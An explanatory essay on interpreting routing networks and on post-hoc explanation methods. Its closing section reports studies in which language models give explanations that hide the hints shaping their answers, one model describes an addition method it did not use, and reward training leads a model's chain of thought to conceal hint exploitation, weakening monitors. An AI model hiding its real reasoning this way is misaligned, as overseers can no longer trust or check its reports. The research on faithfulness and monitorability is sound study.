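A high probe score means that the information is present and that a simple calculation can extract it, but the network may not use it. Zhang and colleagues also probed networks that plan deliveries for vans with limited capacity. They could read the combined size of two customers' orders perfectly before the first attention layer, because the order sizes were part of the input.

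### Two numbers out of 128

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to interfere with it. The bluntest way is ablation, which means deleting part of a representation and seeing what happens to the output. Zhang and colleagues first looked for the numbers in LEHD's final lists on which their probes relied most. Numbers 31 and 97 stood out. They then set various numbers to zero and let LEHD plan rounds of 100 stops:

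| Change to LEHD's final 128 numbers | Optimality gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Number 31 set to zero | 0.90% |
| Number 97 set to zero | 1.80% |
| Numbers 31 and 97 set to zero | 60.43% |
| Numbers 98 and 126 set to zero | 0.62% |
| All set to zero except 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| All set to zero except 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| All set to zero except 21 and 123 | 183.80% |

So LEHD does use numbers 31 and 97, and it can almost do without the other 126. An engineer who deleted the numbers one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much, because 31 and 97 each largely make up for the loss of the other.

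The meaning of the two numbers is less clear. Zhang and colleagues plotted the stops with number 31 on one axis and number 97 on the other. In their example, stop 4 was closer to stop 3, the good choice, than to stop 5, the nearest one on the real map. The plot looks like a map that places LEHD's preferred next stop close by. But LEHD computes each stop's score as a weighted sum of these 128 numbers, so the preference has to be reflected somewhere in the list. The ablation shows where the finished decision is represented, but it doesn't explain how the six layers produced it.

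Zhang and colleagues still used the finding to improve LEHD, by retraining it with a small penalty designed to make it use fewer numbers. In the best case, its gap on 1,000 stops fell from 3.17% to 2.87%.

### Sweeping round the map

Researchers can see some patterns in a network's behavior without looking inside it. Askari and colleagues drew a line from the van's starting stop to its current stop and tracked how the line turned as the route grew. Averaged over many maps, the line turned steadily clockwise for the network POMO, steadily anticlockwise for the network AM, and in no consistent direction for the network LEHD.

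AM and POMO also moved back and forth between the outer and deep parts of each map much more often than LEHD. To measure this, the researchers sorted the stops into layers. They removed the stops that a rubber band stretched around the whole map would touch, then did the same with the remaining stops, and so on.

A route is the same length in either direction, so the goal of finding a short one doesn't explain why AM and POMO, which have much the same design, favor opposite directions. In tests with several vans of limited capacity, AM even produced slightly more clockwise routes than counterclockwise ones.

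The sweep describes an average over many routes. A dispatcher can use it to predict the rough shape of a route, but not to explain why the van went from one particular stop to another.

Knowing about the sweep helps to explain some failures. All three networks had learned on stops scattered evenly over a square, but real customers live in towns. A difference between the cases a system learned from and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. Askari and colleagues tested the networks on clustered stops and on larger maps:

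| Map | LEHD | POMO | AM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stops, uniform | 0.57% | 0.85% | 4.35% |
| 100 stops, clustered | 1.49% | 7.00% | 41.40% |
| 500 stops, uniform | 1.62% | 34.01% | 20.95% |
| 500 stops, clustered | 5.41% | 43.54% | 51.78% |
| 1,000 stops, uniform | 3.21% | 51.84% | 34.82% |
| 1,000 stops, clustered | 9.58% | 66.42% | 75.53% |

Askari and colleagues blame the sweep. Going round while dipping in and out works well enough on an even map, but on a clustered one it makes the van jump back and forth between towns.

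To test the role of the training data, researchers retrained POMO on clustered maps. Its gap on 100 clustered stops fell from 7.00% to 2.61%. The retrained POMO still turned clockwise, but it did most of its dipping in and out within one cluster before moving to the next. The trouble therefore seems to come from dipping in and out across clusters, not from the turning.

This is good evidence that the choice of training maps caused much of the weakness on clusters, but that choice does not explain everything in the table. POMO's performance drops far more when an even map grows from 100 to 500 stops than when 500 stops become clustered, and even the retrained version has a gap of about 25% on 500 stops. Retraining also worsened results on 100 evenly scattered stops, where the gap rose from 0.85% to 3.18%.

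POMO normally does better than these figures because it builds routes from many starting stops and keeps the shortest. Askari and colleagues switched this off to study single routes.

A dispatcher can run one of their tests without any access to the network. Turning a map by 60 degrees does not change which route is shortest. The researchers turned each map to six angles and compared the best and worst results. On 100 clustered stops, the gap varied by 2.4 percentage points for LEHD, 11.6 for POMO and 80 for AM.

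Such failures are common in the field. Ba and colleagues tested representative solvers on kinds of maps missing from the solvers' training data. Many did worse than two simple methods that people can follow completely. One always goes next to the nearest unvisited stop, and the other takes the stops in random order and inserts each into the route.

### The stops after next

LEHD performs better on unfamiliar maps, and Askari and colleagues found a possible reason in its representations. They trained probes on its second-to-last layer to predict the stops LEHD would visit, up to six steps ahead, on rounds of 100 stops. Because a probe might succeed by guessing nearby stops, the researchers also looked separately at cases where LEHD's next stop was not the nearest one.

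| Steps ahead | Correct, all cases | Correct, next stop not the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 15.2% |

Success at one step is unsurprising because this layer is close to the network's output, so the later steps are more interesting. Early in a round, a random guess would be right about 1% of the time, so even 22% accuracy at five steps is well above chance. Probes on AM and POMO did well for the next stop but much worse after that.

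To test whether LEHD uses this information, the researchers tried steering, which means pushing a representation in a chosen direction. Suppose LEHD ranks stop A first and stop B second. The researchers found the next four stops LEHD would visit after B. They pushed the representation of the first towards the pattern that the probe reads as "the van will be here in two steps", and those of the others towards the patterns for three, four and five steps. They did not change the representations of A and B. The pushes were moderate, about a quarter of the size of the original representation.

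LEHD's scores shifted in favour of B. Pushes in random directions, or on stops much further along the route, had little effect. So LEHD's choice of the next stop depends partly on the information about later stops in its representations. Askari and colleagues measured the change in the difference between the two scores, which does not show how often the van would have gone to B.

A second experiment moved the stops on the map and left the network's internals unchanged. When the researchers moved the stops after B closer together, LEHD's preference again shifted towards B, much more than POMO's did. But moving the same stops further apart made no meaningful difference. If LEHD were comparing the lengths of the alternative routes, a longer route after B should have shifted its preference away from B. Later stops evidently affect its choice, though perhaps not in the way they would affect a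 person comparing two plans.

Askari and colleagues liken LEHD to an industrial control method in which a computer plans several steps, carries out the first and then plans again. They also describe earlier studies of routing networks as purely correlational. That is unfair, because Zhang and colleagues also ran a causal experiment when they set two numbers to zero and saw the routes get much worse.

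### A false starting point

Their last main method is activation patching, which replaces a representation with one from elsewhere. The van has to end its round where it began, so a good route should leave the stops near the start until late. To see whether LEHD does this, Askari and colleagues waited until the van was partway round, then replaced the representation of the starting stop with that of another stop the van had already visited. LEHD then calculated as if the round had begun there.

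The researchers compared the order in which LEHD visited the remaining stops before and after the swap. They found the longest series of stops that appears in the same sequence in both orders, even if other stops come in between, and divided its length by the total number of stops. If the original order is A, B, C, D, E and the new one is A, C, B, D, E, both contain the series A, C, D, E, so the score is 0.8.

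When the false start lay in nearly the same direction from the van as the real one, LEHD's score was 0.77. When it lay in nearly the opposite direction, the score dropped to 0.39, and the new route matched the reversed original better, at 0.54. LEHD had often reversed the rest of the round, so it finished near the false start. POMO's score stayed at about 0.96 whatever the direction.

The start matters mainly for the overall direction of LEHD's route. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a stop's representation with an average one. Doing this to the van's current stop disturbed the choice of next stop much more than doing it to the start.

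Together, these experiments describe LEHD fairly well. It chooses the next stop mostly from the van's surroundings, takes a few later stops into account, and sends the van to the far side of the map first so that the return trip is short. But nobody has written down a calculation that would produce LEHD's choices, as Nanda and colleagues did for the network that adds on a circle. The description therefore makes each choice of stop plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

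### Was it the deadline or the load?

Dispatchers work with deadlines and full vans, and they want explanations of single choices. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied six networks that plan rounds for 50 customers under constraints such as van capacity, delivery windows and limits on distance. He combined probes with attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a particular choice. The simplest form of attribution uses the same calculus as training, but to calculate how the score of the chosen stop would change if an input, such as a deadline or the size of an order, changed slightly.

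In one of several tests of the attributions, Afifi altered the data of whichever stop had the highest attribution. This changed the network's choice in 46–52% of steps, compared with 12–27% in copies of the networks with random parameters. The attributions therefore reflect something the networks learned, but about half the time the stop they rank highest does not determine the choice by itself.

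He also trained several copies of each network from different random starting values and compared their explanations. The explanations agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. This need not be an error, because networks that learned the same task can work differently, as the clock and pizza networks did. But a dispatcher could get a different explanation for the same round after a routine retraining.

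The most awkward result was that the methods disagreed. For the simplest type of network, one method attributed about 60% of the decision to order sizes and van capacity, while another put delivery windows first, with over 40%. Both did about equally well when Afifi altered the highest-ranked stop, so this test cannot show which one to believe. A dispatcher who asks whether the deadline or the load sent the van elsewhere will get an answer that depends on the method.

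Another way to explain a choice is to look for a small change, such as a later deadline or a bigger van, that would have led to a different one. Afifi's search found such a change at 32–49% of steps. It tried at most three changes each time, so a longer search might find more.

The way a network handles the constraints limits how much of its behavior can be explained. For three of the six networks, ordinary code removed forbidden stops before the network scored them, and the search never found a change that would have made a forbidden stop acceptable. The other three had learned the constraints from penalties during training, and the search found such a change at 3–6% of steps. Their routes were about one percentage point further from the best known than those of the first three. No dispatchers took part in the study, so nobody knows yet whether such explanations would help them spot a bad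 route.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models are far larger than routing networks and deal with far more varied things, so researchers rarely know in advance which features to train a probe to find. They need a way to discover the features as well as read them. Superposition makes this harder because the features overlap.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each of the first network's representations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the original numbers closely while using few features at a time. In the earlier example of two neurons that store gates, dogs and broken lifts, a successful sparse autoencoder would find the three arrows. A person would still have to look at the stops where each arrow is active to work out that one arrow means "dog". According to Askari and colleagues,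 an earlier study used this method on a routing network and found features that respond to the edge of the map and to clusters of stops.

A list of features does not show how the network gets from one to the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, addresses this with attribution graphs. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, in which a large dictionary of features replaces the original neurons. For a given prompt, they then traced how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the result as a diagram running from the prompt to the answer. To check the diagram, they suppressed or strengthened features in the original model and observed whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

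In one example, they gave the sum 36 + 59 to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

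The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method. The mismatch shows why researchers want to look inside a model as well as ask it to explain its answers.

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even a successful graph is incomplete. It describes a substitute that matches the original model imperfectly, so the researchers add terms for whatever the features miss. It also does not explain the attention weights, which determine how much information passes from one word to another. And a short sum is one of the easier tasks for a language model. The two calculations are therefore a well-supported but incomplete account of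 how the model reached 95.

### Which stop to drop

Some researchers now have more modest goals for interpretability. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after finding that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. Later that year it described a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers judge methods by how well they help with a concrete task rather than by how close they come to fully explaining the network.

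*Beyond Solving* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2026) applied this idea to delivery rounds. A driver has 100 parcels but time for only 99, and the planner has to choose one to leave behind. The sure way to find the parcel whose removal saves the most driving is to replan the round 100 times, leaving out a different stop each time. Narad and colleagues trained a probe to rank the stops from the representations of a routing network, so that the planner could test the removal of only the top five. They call this prescriptive probing, because the probe recommends an action instead of describing the network.

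The researchers used road data from 80 cities, including one-way streets, and compared the probe with a rule of thumb and a similar small model. The rule of thumb deletes a stop, joins its two neighbours and measures the saving. The small model received raw map data instead of the network's representations. With 100 stops, the best choice was among the top five in 69.8% of cases for the probe, 65.5% for the rule of thumb and 30.9% for the model using raw data. The network's representations clearly contain useful information that is hard to get from the map. But a planner who wants a single recommendation would do better with the rule of thumb, whose first choice was right in 42.4% of cases, compared with 36.1% for the probe.

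The advantage disappeared on larger rounds. With 500 stops, the probe's top five included the best choice in 25.0% of cases, compared with 34.1% for the model with the raw data. On a different task, ranking which leg of the route would be worst to lose, combining the representations with the raw data gave the best results. With 500 stops, the combination reached 46.0%, compared with 41.1% for the raw data alone and 20.9% for a rule of thumb.

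Narad and colleagues also compared seven networks on 100 stops with straight-line distances. The probe's top five included the best stop to drop in 70% of cases for POMO, 60% for AM and 40% for LEHD, the lowest of the seven. Yet LEHD's routes were among the better ones, with a gap of 0.56%. Narad and colleagues suggest that LEHD scores badly because it does little computation before the van sets off, which is when they take their readings. The probe's percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a very small test set, so the exact order of the networks may not mean much.

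## How far can an explanation given after the decision be relied on?

Probing a network takes a lot of time and access to its internal numbers. A dispatcher asking about this morning's route has neither, and usually gets a post-hoc explanation instead. This may list how much each input contributed to the choice, or compare the route with an alternative. If the system is a language model, the explanation may be the model's own written reasoning, which people read for the same purpose even though the model usually writes it before its answer.

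### Sharing out ten minutes of delay

The best-known way of measuring contributions comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how members of a team might fairly share what they earn together. They join one at a time, each member gets credit for what the total gains at that moment, and the credits are averages over every possible order of joining. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, treats a model's inputs as the team and its prediction as the earnings. With *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

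φ(*i*) = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any group of inputs without *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction from those inputs alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* are added before *i*.

Suppose a model predicts how late a van will be, and it is raining during rush hour. The two inputs can be included in either order, and each order has a weight of ½. The first model adds 10 minutes only when rain and rush hour coincide. Rain therefore adds nothing if it is included first and 10 minutes if it is included second, so its contribution is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 minutes. The second model adds 5 minutes for rain and 5 for rush hour in either order, so rain again contributes 5 minutes. The same calculation gives rush hour 5 minutes in both models.

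Now the rain stops and the rush hour continues. The first model predicts no delay, and the second predicts 5 minutes. A third model makes things worse:

| Model | Rain only | Rush hour only | Both | Contribution of rain | Prediction if the rain stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 12 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 12 |

The third model predicts that a van will be 12 minutes late in rain alone or rush hour alone, but only 10 minutes late in both, perhaps because fewer people drive to work in the rain. The explanation still attributes 5 minutes of the delay to rain, although the model predicts that the van would be later without it. Rain and rush hour are given 5 minutes each in any model that predicts no delay with neither, 10 minutes with both, and the same delay for rain alone as for rush hour alone.

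The arithmetic is correct. Shapley values divide the 10 minutes, and 5 each is a fair division. But a dispatcher deciding whether to wait for the rain to pass needs the last column of the table, and the contributions do not contain it.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, changes the input in many small ways, records the model's predictions and fits a simple weighted sum to them, counting cases close to the real one more heavily. Suppose today's case counts fully, the two cases with one change count half, and the case with neither rain nor rush hour counts a quarter. The fitted figure for rain is then 6.7 minutes for the first model, 5 for the second and 2.7 for the third, so LIME can distinguish them. If the nearest cases count for still more, the figures approach 10, 5 and −2, which are the minutes the van would save if the rain stopped. If all four cases count equally,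 LIME gives 5, 5 and 5 again. The explanation therefore depends on a setting that the dispatcher probably never sees.

In 2024 Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about all attribution methods with two properties. The contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and some baseline, and an input's contribution in the sum of two models must equal the sum of its contributions in each. Shapley values have both properties. The theorem shows that if the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is with neural networks, someone who sees only the contributions may do no better than a coin toss at predicting how the output would change if an input changed.

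The theorem describes what can happen rather than what always happens, so some attributions for trained networks may still be useful. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend deciding on the exact question first, then answering it by changing the input and running the model again.

Even changing the inputs to see what happens needs care, because many changes produce impossible cases. In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, Afifi (2026) made random changes to all the inputs of delivery problems at once. About 81% of the altered problems were impossible, with orders smaller than zero or delivery windows that closed before they opened. A network will still choose a stop in such a case, but a dispatcher can learn nothing about real rounds from that choice. Shapley values can have the same problem. A network that expects an order size for every customer cannot run with one missing, so the method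 has to substitute a value, which may not fit the rest of the round.

### Checking one explanation against another

Two older studies raised what are now the standard worries about attribution. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real data sets and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the answers. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, to see whether the maps of "important" pixels changed. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so its map should look quite different. With some methods the map hardly changed, because it mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

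Afifi's study of six routing networks has since applied both checks to delivery planning. One explanation method attributed choices to the load, while another attributed them to the deadline. When the simplest type of network had random parameters, altering the stop that the explanation ranked highest changed the network's choice in 27% of steps, more than half the rate after training. With random parameters, the rates for the other two types were only 12% and 14%. A good part of the apparent faithfulness of the simplest network's explanations therefore comes from the network's design before training.

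Retrained copies of a network often differed on which stop was most important, but copies of the simplest network matched on the most important kind of constraint in 95–99% of comparisons. For two of the more complex networks, the figure was about 63%. If a company uses the same explanation method each time, "the load mattered most" is therefore a more repeatable statement than "customer 17 mattered most". A repeatable explanation may still be wrong, since another method may give a different one just as consistently.

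*Constraint-Anchored Attribution* tries to correct one cause of the disagreement. Each customer has two numbers for the delivery window but only one for the order size, so windows can collect more attribution simply because they have more numbers. Afifi multiplies each constraint's total by its shadow price, which is how much the cost of the best plan would fall if that constraint were slightly looser. To test this, he tried 128 random changes at each step, changing one kind of input at a time, and kept the smallest change that altered the network's choice and still left a possible delivery problem. He used the kind of input changed as the right answer when checking the attribution.

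On delivery rounds with 50 customers, load limits and time windows, plain attribution matched this answer in 75% of cases and the corrected version in 97%. On a second problem, in which a van collects prizes within a travel limit, the figures were 35% and 77%. These gains are large, but the test may be easier than it looks. On a third problem, scheduling jobs in a factory, both methods named the same kind of input every time and were always right, so a method that ignored the case entirely could also have had a perfect score. On the delivery rounds, the search pointed mostly to the customers' locations, so "location" might be a good guess for every step. That answer would also be little help to a dispatcher who asked whether the deadline or the load was responsible.

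Afifi also looked for the shortest sufficient explanation, the smallest set of customers whose data would keep the network's choice the same under slight random changes. He found one for 40 of 64 choices, with an average of five customers out of 50. In most of the other 24, the first and second choices had similar scores. A short explanation is therefore likely to be missing for the choices a dispatcher would most want explained.

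### Why this stop and not that one?

A driver who asks why the van is going to C usually means "why C and not D?" An answer that compares the two is called a contrastive explanation. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteExplainer*, built a system for such questions:

1. Keep the route as it is up to the point in question.
2. Send the van to D instead of C.
3. Let a solver plan the best possible remainder of the round.
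4. Compare the two routes, and have a language model put the difference into words.

UPS's game for sceptical managers worked much the same way. For the two-stop round with customers A and B, the system would report that stopping at A first brings the van back 20 minutes later and misses B's deadline. Any driver can understand and check this comparison.

The method works with any route, whether a person or a machine planned it, because it uses no information about how the planner works. For the same reason, the comparison can explain why a route is good but not how the network arrived at it. In the earlier example, RouteExplainer would produce the same explanation whether the network routed the vehicle past A because it was Tuesday or because of A's opening time.

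The comparison can, however, expose a bad decision. If the solver finds that going to D would have made the round shorter, the correct answer to "why not D?" is that there was no good reason. This would probably happen often with the network AM, whose routes on clustered maps are about 41% longer than the best ones. An attribution method would have listed the inputs behind the bad choice without showing that it was bad.

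Kikuta and colleagues also label each leg of a route by its purpose. They remove the delivery windows, keep the earlier part of the route and plan the rest again. The label is "route length" if the van still goes to the same next stop, and "time window" if it goes elsewhere. This method is unreliable on the two-stop round. Without the windows, visiting A first takes as long as visiting B first, so the label depends on which order the solver happens to return. The same tie affects the first leg of any round whose distances are the same in both directions, because the reversed round is just as short.

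Replanning for every leg takes time, so Kikuta and colleagues trained a network to predict the labels. On rounds with delivery windows, it scored 92–95 out of 100 on a measure that weights each label equally, and it labelled 10,000 routes in about a second instead of several minutes. On a harder problem with three labels, it scored 67–79. These scores measure agreement with the labelling rule, not whether the rule identifies the right reason.

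Kikuta and colleagues give only one example as evidence that the finished explanations help people, a sightseeing tour of Kyoto. The tourist asks why the route goes from the Fushimi Inari shrine to the Ginkaku-ji temple rather than to another temple, Kiyomizu-dera. Part of the explanation is that going to Kiyomizu-dera would leave no chance to visit the Kyoto Geishinkan, the state guest house. The researchers judged the explanation themselves and found it useful.

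In his introduction, Afifi criticises RouteExplainer for producing impossible cases in about 81% of delivery problems, but that figure comes from his own experiment, in which he randomly changed orders and delivery windows. RouteExplainer changes the choice of stop, not the orders or delivery windows, so the experiment does not support his criticism.

### Four people with different questions

Which explanation is useful depends on who is asking. Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, distinguish four roles: the model owner who designed or commissioned the system, the operator who uses it, the affected party who lives with the result, and the oversight body that checks it. In a delivery company they might ask the following:

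| Asker | Question | A test that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Which limits shape our routes most? | Loosen each limit in turn and plan again |
| Operator (dispatcher) | Will this route fail if traffic gets 15% worse? | Plan with travel times 15% longer |
| Affected party (driver) | Why did I get this round and not that one? | Swap the rounds and compare the results for everyone |
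| Oversight body (regulator) | Do some groups of drivers get worse rounds? | Compare the rounds of different groups over many months |

The obvious tests, listed in the last column, all involve running the system again or looking at many of its results. An explanation of a single round is not enough for the regulator, because unfairness to the newest drivers may show up only across many rounds.

In their call to action, Aydın and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a delivery driver expects Route A but the system assigns Route B. They suggest telling the driver that roadworks affect Route A, which respects the driver's experience and takes one sentence. This is sensible if the roadworks made the difference. To find out, the company has to remove the roadworks from the data and plan the route again. If the system still picks Route B, the explanation did not give the driver the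 real reason for the choice.

Schild and colleagues, whose 2025 work Aydın and colleagues describe, build this kind of check into the explanation. They look for a small set of traffic conditions that is enough to explain why the recommended route differs from the one a driver would take on empty roads. Suppose Route A normally takes 20 minutes and Route B takes 24. Today a jam on a bridge adds 8 minutes to A, roadworks add another 2, and a slow junction adds 1 minute to B. The jam alone makes A slower than B, at 28 minutes against 24, so "the bridge is jammed" is a sufficient explanation. The roadworks alone would leave A faster, at 22 minutes, so "there are roadworks" is true but does not explain why the system recommends B.

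Zhang et al. (2025), in *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, use a language model to let people ask in ordinary words how a plan would change if a constraint were altered. They recompute the plan, measure the change, and have the language model describe it. The replanning is reliable, but the description depends on how accurately the language model reports the result.

Counterfactual explanations name a change that would have led to a different decision, but the person affected may be unable to make that change. Aydın and colleagues give the example of telling job applicants that they would have been hired if they had been younger. This explanation may be entirely faithful to how the system decided, and an oversight body would want to know it, but the applicants cannot act on it.

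Claims about explainable optimisation sometimes go well beyond the research. The University of Surrey's press release *We trust AI with life and death decisions* warns of "blind trust" in systems that route ambulances and plan drone missions, and its headline adds that people do not challenge them. The study behind it, by Garn and Amirghasemi, is much narrower. According to its abstract, it uses the knapsack problem, a textbook exercise in choosing which items to pack, to show that machine learning can solve such problems and that existing methods can explain the results. The abstract reports no work on ambulances or drones and no measurement of trust. The press release also credits the research with introducing a framework for tailoring explanations, but the abstract describes only applying one, called SAGE, which *Real-World Efficacy of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using the SAGE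 Framework* (Mill, Garn and Turner, 2024) had already used.

The approach is reasonable, but it explains a learned model's solutions to packing problems. If a company's real planning software works differently, the explanation may not match it. The press release gives "too many heavy items were selected" as a sample explanation, and a small example shows how such an answer could mislead. A drone can carry 10 kilograms. One parcel weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £30, and two others weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £24 each. The best load is the two lighter parcels, worth £48, although the heavy one has the highest value per kilogram. The heavy parcel was not too heavy for the drone, since it would fit easily on its own. Forcing it into the load and packing again shows the real reason it was left out, which is that neither of the others fits in the remaining 4 kilograms, so the drone would carry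 £18 less.

### Asking the model itself

Language models can write a fluent explanation of almost anything, including their own answers. The model that added 36 and 59 by one method and described another is only one case. To find out how common such mismatches are, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether it appears in the model's chain of thought, its written working.

Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results for two models trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its text in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

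Young repeated the test with 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those with a written hint. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to this share. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 56% and 81%.

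The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, far higher than in Anthropic's results. Much of the difference must come from the test, because the rate for DeepSeek-R1, the one model in both studies, rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young made his hints more explicit, and his judge accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgement. The model may also have changed since 2025.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young also scored the same texts with a second procedure, which first searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to three other language models:

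| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, word search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's hint probably arises because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. A model might write that the professor favours B, work through the question at length and arrive at B as if independently. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 was told to look for reasoning that depended on the hint. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the procedure that began with the word search, but seventh when Claude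 Sonnet 4 was the judge. Nobody checked a sample of the verdicts by hand, so nobody can say which ranking is more accurate.

In some of the 10,276 cases, the hint may not have influenced the answer, so there would have been no influence to acknowledge. Young counted a hint as influential whenever the answer switched to the suggested one, but when a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers, it can switch for trivial reasons, such as a slight change in wording.

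Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but the word counts do not show this, because a short final answer leaves out most of the working, whatever that working contains. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn that a hint was involved.

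Hints are artificial, so other researchers have looked for mismatches without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. If a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one answer did not come from comparing the rivers, even if the model argues well for both. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves less often than others, but they still did so.

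In another kind of test, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and models often gave the same answer anyway. A model might still use a written step when it is there and manage without it when it is not, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) goes too far in taking this result as proof that the answer did not depend on the written steps. The routing network LEHD could similarly lose either of two important numbers but not both.

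Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls it an "open validation problem", since the results of different tests vary between tasks and models. There are some promising ways to detect unfaithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps that should logically support an answer with the steps that actually influenced it. The more the two differed, the less certain the model tended to be of its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal representations. Such a classifier learns from examples already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so its results depend on a disputed definition of faithfulness.

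### What an unfaithful account is still good for

A chain of thought can leave things out and still be worth reading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which a step belongs in a faithful explanation only if changing it can change the answer. By this standard, a statement is irrelevant if the model reaches the same result after someone replaces it with its opposite. But the paper also accepts that a text can be informative about the internal computation without matching it step for step.

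Some researchers therefore prefer to ask about monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the text can detect behaviour that matters, such as cheating on a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, titled a 2025 post on the subject "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". The best argument for this view is that a model may have to write out its reasoning when a problem is hard. It can follow a hint that the answer is B without writing anything down, but to work out whether a van can meet six deadlines, it may need to write down the six arrival times because it cannot do the whole calculation at once. A wrong time will then usually lead to a wrong conclusion, and a reader can find the error in the text. Hint tests use influences that a model can follow without writing anything down, so they probably make chains of thought look less informative than they are on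 hard problems.

How informative an explanation is also depends on whether it mentions a bad influence. In a hypothetical set of 300 answers, a hint has changed 100, and 10% of the explanations for the other 200 mention the hint too. If 70% of the explanations for changed answers mention it, as in Young's study, 90 explanations mention the hint in total, and it changed the answer in 70 of those cases. Of the 210 explanations that don't mention it, 30, or 14%, accompany a changed answer. If the rate of mention is only 25%, as in Anthropic's study, that figure rises to 75 of 255, or 29%, which is hardly better than the 33% the reader would have assumed without reading anything. A mention is worth following up in either case, but the absence of one is reassuring only if the model's explanations usually mention real influences.

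That rate can vary with the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This works very well for a monitor looking for harm, even though the text as a whole is badly unfaithful. But Young also cites Anthropic's tests, in which training rewarded a model for exploiting hints and its chain of thought mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

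Monitorability can change from one model to the next, so a good result for an old model is weak evidence about its successor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

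## Can a readable method replace an opaque one, and at what cost?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that decisions such as those on parole and medical treatment should be made with interpretable models, not black boxes explained afterwards. She mainly criticizes explanation models, which are simple models that imitate a black box. If the imitation always matched, the simple model could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and someone reading an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

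This is a strong argument against explanations that imitate the opaque system, but some don't. RouteExplainer answers "why C and not D?" by comparing two routes, and these comparisons can all be right even though they couldn't replace the planner.

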